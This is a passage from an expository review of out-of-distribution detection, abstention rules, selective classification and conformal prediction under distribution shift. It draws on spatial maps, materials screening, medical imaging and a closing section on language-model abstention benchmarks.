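By these rounded figures, about 4% of the map lay outside the area but accounted for roughly half of the total squared error. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error.

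A more common way to find doubtful predictions from a random forest is to measure how much the predictions of its trees differ. In this simulation, large differences did not coincide with large errors. Far from the training data, the trees can all give similar wrong answers, because each one returns an average of values from that data. For models of toxicity, though, Tetko and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the spread of predictions was the most reliable guide, so the best method seems to depend on the field.

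### What the map's boundary depends on

The simulations favoured the method in one respect, because the predictors fully determined the mapped quantity. In practice, two places can have the same rainfall and temperature but different soils. If the model has no data on soil, the index can be zero at a place where the prediction is badly wrong.

The scale of measurement also affects which training place counts as nearest. Suppose a new place gets 300 mm of rain and the training places got 100 mm and 600 mm. The drier place is nearer in millimetres, but the wetter one is nearer on a logarithmic scale, because it gets twice as much rain as the new place while the drier one gets a third as much. Meyer and Pebesma point out that changing the scale would strongly affect the area of applicability but would not affect the random forest's predictions.

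The index also depends only on the nearest training place, so a lone outlier counts as much as a dense cluster. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a later addition to the software, which counts how many training places lie within the threshold.

The boundary depends most on how the researchers form the folds. If the training places lie in clusters, random folds separate close neighbours, which makes both the cross-validation error and the threshold small. In a clustered example, Meyer and Pebesma got a cross-validation error of 0.021 with random folds, and the actual error inside the resulting area was 0.024. When they held out whole clusters instead, the cross-validation error was 0.039, the actual error was 0.043, and the area was considerably larger. Each cross-validation error was close to the actual error in its own area, but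 the smaller one does not apply to the larger area.

*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) shows how large this mistake can be. It cites a global map of nematodes for which R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with folds that kept neighbouring places together.

Linnenbrink and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a random forest predicted forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 variables. Random folds underestimated the error when the training places were clustered, and holding out whole blocks of land usually overestimated it. A newer method forms folds so that the distances between them match the distances between the training places and the rest of the map. It was reliable except when the model had to predict a wholly separate region, where it also underestimated the error. Counting only the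 predictions inside the area of applicability brought the error estimates closer to the true error, but left part of the map blank.

### Density and the search for unusual materials

A density method avoids the problem of the lone outlier. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the n training cases and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(x − xᵢ),

where K is the shape of the bump. The value is high where many training cases lie close together and nearly zero far from all of them.

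In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used this method to search for new materials. The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface, and devices that emit electrons need materials with a low one. The researchers trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces whose work functions had been computed with quantum-mechanical calculations.

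The model's average error was 0.12 electronvolts (eV) on materials that were not in its training data. But when the researchers trained it only on surfaces with values between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on surfaces outside that range, the average error was 1.87 eV, because the model averages training values, and an average can't fall outside their range.

Meng and colleagues turned the density into a dissimilarity score and rejected surfaces that scored above 0.97. They chose this cutoff because the typical error there reached about half the standard deviation of the data. The method's inventors had accepted twice that error. Meng and colleagues say that no cutoff is universal and that each user has to decide how much error is tolerable. In their test, the cutoff wrongly accepted 0.64% of all cases. Only about one case in ten was unreliable by this standard, so the cutoff missed roughly 6%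 of the unreliable ones.

The gate passed about 95% of the 11 million surfaces in the search. Meng and colleagues then ran quantum-mechanical calculations on about 1,500 of the most promising and found 209 with a work function below 2 eV and 227 above 6 eV. About 80% of the model's predictions agreed with the calculations within the margins of error.

These calculations covered only surfaces that had passed the gate, so they can't show how many good candidates it rejected. It may have rejected some of the best, because the researchers were looking for high values and it flagged every training surface above 7 eV as outside the domain. A gate has a drawback in this kind of search because it is most likely to reject unusual cases.

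### Two scores for neural networks

Most detectors of out-of-distribution inputs for neural classifiers use numbers that the network computes. Distances between raw images work poorly because moving a picture slightly to one side can change nearly every pixel. The developer picks a threshold and a score s(x) based on the network's numbers, and the program rejects any input that scores below the threshold.

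Maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence in its leading class:

s(x) = max over c of p(y = c | x).

An input with class probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% scores 0.9, and one with 40%, 35% and 25% scores 0.4.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features e(x), which are the numbers in the last layer before the answer. The developer computes the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

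s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

A distance-based score is low if the input is far from every class average, relative to the usual spread. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a 3-unit difference from the average adds 9 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but only 1 if it is in the second.

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs and report either the AUROC or the pass rate. The pass rate here is the share of foreign inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

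### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither maximum softmax probability nor Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input came from a different distribution, which is what a detector has to determine. The first measures the network's confidence in its label, and the second measures how unusual the input's features are.

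In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. A network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur, for example, so the training doesn't require it to learn how a cat differs from a dog.

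A better score can't recover information that the features don't contain. To estimate how much they do contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign images, using features from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on the foreign images gave the classifier an advantage over any real detector, whose developer doesn't know which foreign images will arrive. It still couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder collections, and its AUROC remained below 0.95 even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data.

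Li and colleagues conclude that no method based on these features could do better. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. But a real detector would have to find that boundary without any foreign examples.

Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues tried several sets of feature directions and kept the one that best separated the foreign images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of foreign images made detection worse for others, such as photographs of textures or of plants and animals.

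Maximum softmax probability can also be low for familiar images. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network may not give any single label a high probability. Scores of this type separated such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Foreign images can also receive high confidence, as expected given that networks are overconfident far from their data. Confidence on striped textures, which belonged to no class, was about the same as on familiar images. Across 14 networks, an average of over 60% of foreign images passed as familiar when judged by confidence and similar scores.

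### Attempts to repair the detectors

One remedy, outlier exposure, works like Hein and colleagues' training on noise but uses real foreign images. The training minimises

loss on familiar images + α · loss on outliers,

where the correct answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most kinds of foreign image, but not of handwritten digits, which looked quite unlike the outliers in training. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, for which the user would have wanted an answer.

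Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as belonging to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But the networks agree more as they are trained on more familiar data, even though this training doesn't make a foreign input any more familiar. Li and colleagues experimented with a related method, which represents uncertainty about a single network's parameters, and found that it got worse at detecting foreign inputs as they added training data.

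Another approach is to model the familiar inputs directly and reject any input with a low probability density p(x). This can fail even with a perfect model, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Input x | Density among familiar inputs | How much likelier x is among foreign inputs |
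|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.002 times as likely |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 2.7 times as likely |

A density check would reject −2 before 1.5, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. The check's AUROC is 0.86. Rejecting the largest numbers gives 0.92, but a developer who has never seen a foreign input can't know that foreign numbers tend to be large.

### When all the training data come from one domain

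Specialised models can fail to detect out-of-place inputs that any person would notice. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Domain Feature Collapse*. If every training image is a microscope picture of colon tissue, knowing that a picture shows tissue doesn't help to tell one tissue type from another, so training may discard this information.

They prove a version of this claim. Let x_d be the features that mark the domain, such as the general look of a tissue picture, and x_y the features that determine the class. Let z be the network's internal representation, y the label, and I(a; b) the mutual information of a and b, which is zero if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The theorem assumes that training minimises

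I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

so it keeps as little information about the image as it can while still predicting the label. It also assumes that x_d and x_y are independent and that all training images share one domain. Keeping information about x_d then raises the first term without helping with the label, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that the loss of information may be partial. They ran tests on 11 specialised data sets, including satellite images, playing cards and diseased leaves. In each, they held back a third of the classes to serve as foreign images from the same domain, and they also used images from other domains. The table gives pass rates for one type of network, averaged over ten of the data sets.

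| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60% | 16% |
| Distance in the features of a general-purpose network | 80% | 1% |
| General-purpose filter, then distance in the specialised features | 64% | 2.5% |

For a network trained on colon tissue, maximum softmax probability failed to flag 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of textures, but only 3% of chest X-rays. Mahalanobis distance did fairly well on most other domains. The specialised features must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the domain, so their collapse is far from complete.

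The remedy in the last row uses two gates. The first rejects images from other domains using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on a wide variety of pictures, which can distinguish a tissue slide from a digit. The second looks for new classes using the specialised network's features. This nearly solves the problem of images from other domains but doesn't help with new classes, which still get through about 64% of the time. A pathologist is more likely to meet an unfamiliar type of tissue than a handwritten digit, and less likely to notice the model's mistake on it.

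### What the proofs rule out

Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether any method could learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the answer. It defines detection as learnable if some method's error approaches that of the best available gate as the training data grow. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and foreign inputs in a given set, without the method knowing how many inputs will be foreign.

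They prove that this is impossible if the set includes every combination, because familiar and foreign inputs can then overlap. A made-up example shows why. Suppose two clinics have the same usual photographs, 10% of which are too dark to show anything, and half of all inputs at each clinic are foreign. The foreign inputs are pictures of car parks at one clinic and images that are completely dark too at the other. The gate always rejects car parks. The table shows the share of all inputs that the gate gets wrong.

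| | Foreign inputs show car parks | Foreign inputs are dark |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts dark photographs | 0% | 50% |
| Gate rejects dark photographs | 5% | 5% |

The best rule is to accept dark photographs at the first clinic but reject them at the second. Since the training data are identical, a method must produce the same rule for both, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Even when overlap is ruled out, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for gates built from a standard type of neural network, it is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^1,888 possible grey images of just 28 by 28 pixels. A method with no other information about images can only learn which ones are familiar by being trained on those images, so the guarantee has no practical value here.

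Fang and colleagues also report more encouraging results, for example when foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability. The usual definition, uniform learnability, requires one amount of training data to be enough in every situation, while the weaker one lets the amount vary. The weaker requirement is reasonable, but a developer who doesn't know which situation applies may not know when there is enough data.

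The proofs therefore show only that a detector needs some assumption about what foreign inputs look like, and a developer who has a good assumption can use it.

### Does a gate have to catch every shift?

A user may not care where an input came from as long as the model's output is right. On this view, a gate should catch only the shifts that cause errors. Li and colleagues agree in part, saying that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images or images from another hospital's scanner than one that only flags them.

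Some of the apparent failures look better by this standard. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and a check based on the model's confidence accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so many of the model's answers may well have been right. Low confidence on a photograph with several objects may be a useful warning, even though the photograph is familiar.

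The maps also support the view. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the typical error was more than five times as large outside the area as inside it, though they stress that a dissimilar place need not have a large error. In the tissue slides that Pizzochero and Ratti studied, wrong answers also tended to be farther from the training data than right ones.

The argument doesn't apply to new classes, because a classifier that never learned the class "dog" is wrong about every dog. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 familiar images, mislabels 4% of them, and also gets 50 images of new classes. It is wrong about 90 of the 1,050, or 8.6%. Now add a gate that passes 95% of the familiar images and 60% of the new-class images, roughly as in Yang and colleagues' tests, and assume it rejects familiar images regardless of whether their labels are right. The classifier is then wrong about 68 of the 980 images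 that pass, or 6.9%. The gate has blocked 22 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

If the 50 images came from another domain and the gate let only one of them through, the error rate would fall to 4.1%, almost the rate on familiar images alone. So whether a gate is worth having depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the model receives.

A gate that checks only inputs also can't detect a stricter definition of disease or a change of purpose, because the photographs can stay the same in both cases. Someone still has to compare the outputs with correct labels and ask what the user wants to know.

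### A gate has conditions of its own

A developer needs examples to set the gate's threshold. Familiar inputs are enough to set how many familiar inputs the gate will reject, but measuring how many foreign inputs it will let through requires foreign examples. The developer has to guess which ones to collect, and the hamsters and mice show what can happen when the guess is wrong. Like any test score, a pass rate measured on digits and textures can be relied on only for similar inputs.

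Unusual images among the familiar examples can also make a filter too loose. Yang and colleagues set the threshold of their general-purpose filter so that it passed 99% of the training images. Their rock pictures included some oddities, such as a marble countertop, and the threshold had to be loose enough to pass most of them. At this setting, one detector let through 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the share of training images passed to 98% reduced that figure to 27.9%, but a developer without images from other domains could not have known this.

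The thresholds for maps and materials also rest on particular tests. Meyer and Pebesma recommend the 95th percentile with reservations, because all their simulations had a similar design. Meng and colleagues measured how error grows with dissimilarity among surfaces that already had calculated values, then assumed the same pattern for millions of others. They had some reason to assume this, because both sets of surfaces cover the same 80 or so chemical elements.

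When foreign inputs are rare, most of a gate's alarms are false, as with a test for a rare disease. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs are foreign and the gate rejects 5% of the familiar ones, at least 98% of its alarms will be false. If a clinic buys a new camera, the gate may reject far more than 5% of ordinary patients' images, much as the image check did in Thailand.

A second gate could check whether the first is being used within its conditions, but it would also need a threshold and examples. A developer can publish which foreign inputs the gate was tested on, as Yang and colleagues do. A laboratory that wants to use their filter for colon tissue can see that it stops chest X-rays, digits and street scenes, but that it was not tested on colon slides with a different stain. The laboratory could try the filter on some of those slides before relying on it.

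## Do abstention rules and error guarantees survive a change of conditions?

An abstention rule sets how confident a model must be before it answers, and leaves the other cases to a person. It uses the model's own confidence rather than a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a rate the user chooses. Developers usually set up both methods with data from the training distribution, so users need some reason to expect the same error rates elsewhere.

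### Chow's rule

The standard abstention rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in terms of costs. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Let p be the probability that the model's leading answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs c. So the model should answer when 1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as

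p ≥ 1 − c.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as a referral to a specialist, so c = 0.2. The model should answer when p is at least 80%. At p = 90%, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half that of a referral. At p = 70%, the expected loss is 0.3, so a referral is better.

The rule can do harm if the stated confidence is wrong. Take 100 cases for which the model reports 90% confidence.

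| | Cost of answering all 100 | Cost of abstaining on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right 90% of the time | 10 | 20 |
| The model is right 60% of the time | 40 | 20 |

Under the rule, the model answers in both situations because its reported confidence is the same. In the second situation, answering leads to twice the loss of never answering.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that exact probabilities aren't necessary. With c = 0.2, it matters only whether p exceeds 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. They therefore train classifiers to determine directly which side of the threshold a case is on. But these classifiers also learn from the training distribution, so they can put a case on the wrong side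 when conditions change.

How well the rule works depends on the kind of shift. Covariate shift leaves the true p for each input unchanged, so the only danger is that the model estimates p badly for inputs that were rare in training. Label shift and concept shift change p. In the earlier example of a disease test, 69% of positive results were right where the disease was common, but only 16% where it was rare. If c is 0.4, the model should report a positive result where the disease is common. Where it is rare, reporting a positive result gives an average loss of 0.84, about twice the loss from abstaining.

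### Answer rate and selective risk

Users who can't put a price on errors can look at how the error rate changes as the model answers more cases. This takes two numbers:

- answer rate = cases answered / all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Research papers often call the answer rate "coverage". Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user lets it answer only the cases where it is most confident.

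| Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 90 | 12 | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the curve of selective risk against answer rate for a perfect ordering, in which all 80 right answers come before the 20 wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to whether an answer is right, the selective risk would be about 20% at every answer rate, and abstaining would only reduce the number of answers.

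*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between a model's curve, which plots accuracy against the share of cases it answers, and the best possible curve to five sources. Some cases are ambiguous, so even an ideal model would get some of them wrong. The model may be too simple, or its confidence may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test set adds chance error, and a distribution shift can widen the gap further.

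They also show that the usual correction for overconfidence does little to close this gap. It rescales the confidence values but rarely changes their order, so the model still makes nearly the same mistakes at each answer rate. Rescaling does help a user who applies Chow's rule, because that rule compares the model's confidence with a fixed threshold.

### Confidence under shift

The curve usually gets worse under shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured it on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system. As the shift became more severe, the curve moved further from the best possible one, so abstaining became less effective at removing errors.

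Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues ran a larger test on satellite and aerial images (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images at five levels of severity.

The researchers measured overconfidence with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On clean images it was about 0.04, or four percentage points. The table gives the error at the middle level of cloud, before and after they rescaled the confidence with a constant fitted to clean images.

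| Encoders first trained on | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

A 40-point gap is larger than the 30 points that doubled the cost in the example of Chow's rule. The correction made no real difference because it had used only clean images. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat at this level of cloud, but for one encoder it worsened calibration at the highest level. Using a Gaussian process as the classifier instead roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

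Abstaining stopped helping as the images got worse. On clean images, leaving out the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy on the rest. On degraded images, this gain shrank to about zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. At the highest level of cloud, the models were still overconfident, although their average accuracy was 15%.

Lehmann and colleagues used simulated cloud, which differs from real cloud, and they didn't retrain the encoders. Retraining them might have changed the result. The experiment still covers a common way of using such models, in which many users share one encoder and each adds a small classifier.

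### Who gets the wrong answers

Abstention can also affect groups of people differently. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets in which models were known to rely on shortcuts. One contained chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

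Jones and colleagues found that average accuracy rose on all five data sets when the models abstained more, but accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy rose less or even fell. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, lowering the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

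This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. The made-up numbers below are for 900 patients whom a shortcut helps and 100 whom it misleads.

| | Shortcut helps | Shortcut misleads | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if the model always answers | 846 of 900 (94%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 894 of 1,000 (89%) |
| Right if it answers only when confident | 686 of 700 (98%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 702 of 740 (95%) |

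A hospital that looked only at the last column would conclude that abstaining made the model safer. If the hospital then used the model in a clinic where the shortcut misleads the model on every patient, abstaining would lower accuracy from 48% to 40%.

Jones and colleagues found that the disparity shrinks if developers first train the model to be about equally accurate in every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all the groups. But this training requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, and they often don't.

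### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction offers something that the abstention rules lack, a guarantee that holds for any model, however poor. The version that people use most, split conformal prediction, works like this for a 90% target:

1. Fit the model, then set aside 99 labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high if the true answer fits the prediction badly. For a model that predicts a number, the score can be the size of the error. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability of the true class.
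3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

For example, if a model predicts a hospital stay of 6 days, a cut-off of 2.5 days gives an interval from 3.5 to 8.5 days. For a classifier that predicts diagnoses, a cut-off of 0.7 gives the set of all diagnoses with a probability of at least 30%. If the probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two. This amounts to partial abstention, since the set excludes one diagnosis but leaves the choice between the other two open.

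The guarantee requires the 99 calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, set out in full, is short:

- If the order carries no information, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%.
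- If it is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration score.
- The true answer is then in the set, because its score is at or below the cut-off.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality. A bad model has large errors on the calibration cases, which makes the cut-off high and the sets too wide to be of much use.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, give an example from drug research, where a model predicted whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. With exchangeable data and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the correct answer for 93% of all molecules, but only for 79% of those that can't pass.

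### Losing the guarantee

When conditions change, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose 980 of 1,000 calibration cases come from one group of patients, for whom the sets contain the truth about 90% of the time. The other 20 come from a second group with larger errors, for whom the same cut-off works only 60% of the time. The average is still about 90%. If half of the new patients belong to the second group, it falls to

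0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

The rate of misses has risen from 10% to 25%, and the user has no way to see this from the sets themselves.

Tibshirani and colleagues produced a similar drop with 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew test cases unevenly, which shifted two of the five input variables, including sound frequency, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. With a 90% target, the intervals contained the true value for 90.2% of ordinary test cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. The typical width of the intervals was the same for both groups.

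### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the method by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration.

The cut-off is then the score at which the weighted share of scores reaches 90%. This calculation includes the new case, which gets its own weight and is treated as having an infinite score. In the patient example, the second group makes up 2% of the calibration cases and 50% of the new ones, so each of its 20 calibration cases gets a weight of 25, and each of the other 980 gets about 0.5. The second group now has half of the total weight, which matches its share of the new patients.

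In the wing experiment, using the true weights raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 82.2% to 90.8%. The researchers then estimated the weights instead, by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, and the share was 91.0%. This method requires new inputs but no labels for them.

The method makes three assumptions about the shift:

- The relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), has not changed. Otherwise, the errors on calibration cases are no guide to the errors on new cases, whatever their weights. A variant for label shift assumes instead that P(X | Y) has not changed.
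- Every kind of new input also occurs in the calibration distribution. No weight can make up for a group that is missing altogether.
- The user knows the weights or can estimate them well. This was fairly easy with five variables, but it is much harder with images or long medical records.

Reweighting also reduces the effective number of calibration cases, commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw². In the patient example this is 78, so the 1,000 calibration cases are worth no more than 78 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the actual coverage, the share of sets that contain the truth, then varies more from one calibration sample to the next.

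Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose the weights. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns the weights using unlabelled cases from the new setting, with 300 such cases in its main experiments.

### A bound for unknown shifts

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach. Their weights don't depend on the data, and the user fixes them in advance according to how far each calibration case can be trusted. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the cases are independent, then

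coverage ≥ target − 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Suppose a clinic has one calibration case from each of the last 99 days, and the distribution k days ago is at a distance of 0.001k from today's. With equal weights and a 90% target, the bound guarantees 80.1% coverage. If each case instead gets 5% less weight than the next day's case, the guarantee rises to 86.3%, because the oldest cases count for less.

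If the weights fell too fast, for example by 15% a day, the calibration cases would carry too little weight to support a 90% claim, and the interval would become infinitely wide.

The bound holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and is no weaker than the ordinary guarantee if there is no shift. But the user doesn't know the distances. Barber and colleagues say that a rough idea of the shift is often enough to choose sensible weights, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent data. In Barber and colleagues' test on Australian electricity data, such weights kept coverage near 90% during a period when the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that. But a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere may have no recent cases of its own. If all the calibration cases are far from the new ones, every choice of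 weights gives either a useless bound or very wide intervals.

Reweighting can therefore handle a large shift if the user knows what has changed and the relation between input and outcome is stable. If nobody has identified the shift, fixed weights can handle it, but only if some of the calibration cases are still close to the new ones.

### New kinds of molecule

Srivastava and Kassetty tested what happens when the calibration cases come from different conditions than the test cases. They trained a model to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, then tested it on 832 molecules whose scaffolds (core structures) did not occur in the training data. They changed only the calibration cases and kept the target at 90%.

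| Calibration cases | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 441 molecules with scaffolds from the training data | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| 428 molecules with new scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

For the model that predicts passage into the brain, coverage stayed above 95% with either set of calibration cases. So coverage can stay high despite a shift, but calibrating on familiar scaffolds did not guarantee this.

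The researchers also examined which molecules the model would abstain on if it left out those with the widest intervals. Interval width was more strongly correlated with how much the measured values varied among similar training molecules (0.31) than with how unfamiliar the molecule was (0.18). Once the researchers controlled for this variation, the correlation with unfamiliarity fell to 0.07. The model's errors, however, were more closely related to unfamiliarity than to the variation. The analysis can't fully separate the two properties, because unfamiliar molecules have fewer close neighbours.

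Abstaining didn't help the researchers find better molecules either. Of the 124 molecules with the highest predicted values, 61.5% actually had high values. That share was 59.1% when the researchers first discarded the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals. The version of conformal prediction they used can't improve this choice, because it widens every interval by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

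### Labels from the new setting

Calibrating on the new scaffolds worked, but it required 428 labelled molecules with those scaffolds. Methods that use only unlabelled cases have to make assumptions instead. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows why by constructing pairs of shifts that look identical without labels. In all 180 comparisons, the label-free methods gave the same output for both shifts in a pair. If the two shifts require different prediction sets, that output must be too small for one or needlessly large for the other.

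A user who can get labels may not need many. A finite cut-off requires at least nine calibration cases when the coverage target is 90%. With 99 cases drawn at random from the new setting, actual coverage averages at least 90% and usually lies between about 84% and 95%, depending on the cases drawn. A clinic could collect that many by having specialists grade the eyes of 99 of its own patients, but it would have to repeat this after buying a new camera.

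## Do language models know when not to answer or act?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so it can abstain when none of them is probable enough. A language model accepts any text, including questions for which no definite answer is right. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. Without the dog's weight, any dose the chatbot names is a guess. A check for unusual inputs wouldn't catch this, because the question is in ordinary English and about a common subject.

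The example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which sorts such questions into six kinds. The other examples in the table are made up.

| Why no definite answer is right | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? |
| The question rests on a false premise | How did Germany win the 2022 World Cup? (Argentina won it) |
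| The answer may have changed since training ended | Who is the prime minister now? |
| The answer depends on personal views | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| The situation lacks a necessary detail | The dog's dose |
| The question is ambiguous | What is the population of Cambridge? (England or Massachusetts) |

A model may also not have learned the answer to a perfectly good question, such as the filing deadline in an obscure tax rule.

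The best reply differs from case to case. The chatbot should ask for the dog's weight, correct the mistake about the World Cup, and say how old its information about the prime minister is. Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these as abstention, along with "I don't know" and replies that answer only part of the question, but Chow's rule allows only one alternative to answering, with a fixed penalty.

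### Unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta shortlisted 82 existing data sets and kept 17. They made three more from well-known maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. A problem that begins "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5" would then read only "How many apples does she have left?" The 20 data sets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones.

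The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Some models abstained on nearly all the questions in a set that nobody knows how to answer, but on almost none in a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but Qwen still did poorly on many questions with missing details, false premises or no agreed answer. Meta's Llama models abstained about equally often whether they had 8 billion parameters or 405 billion.

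Models that gave more correct answers weren't always better at abstaining. They abstained better on the shortened maths problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since their training. A model that has learned more facts may be more likely to repeat an outdated one.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models are weak evidence. The sample contained only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the judge may have been more or less accurate on replies from models that write differently.

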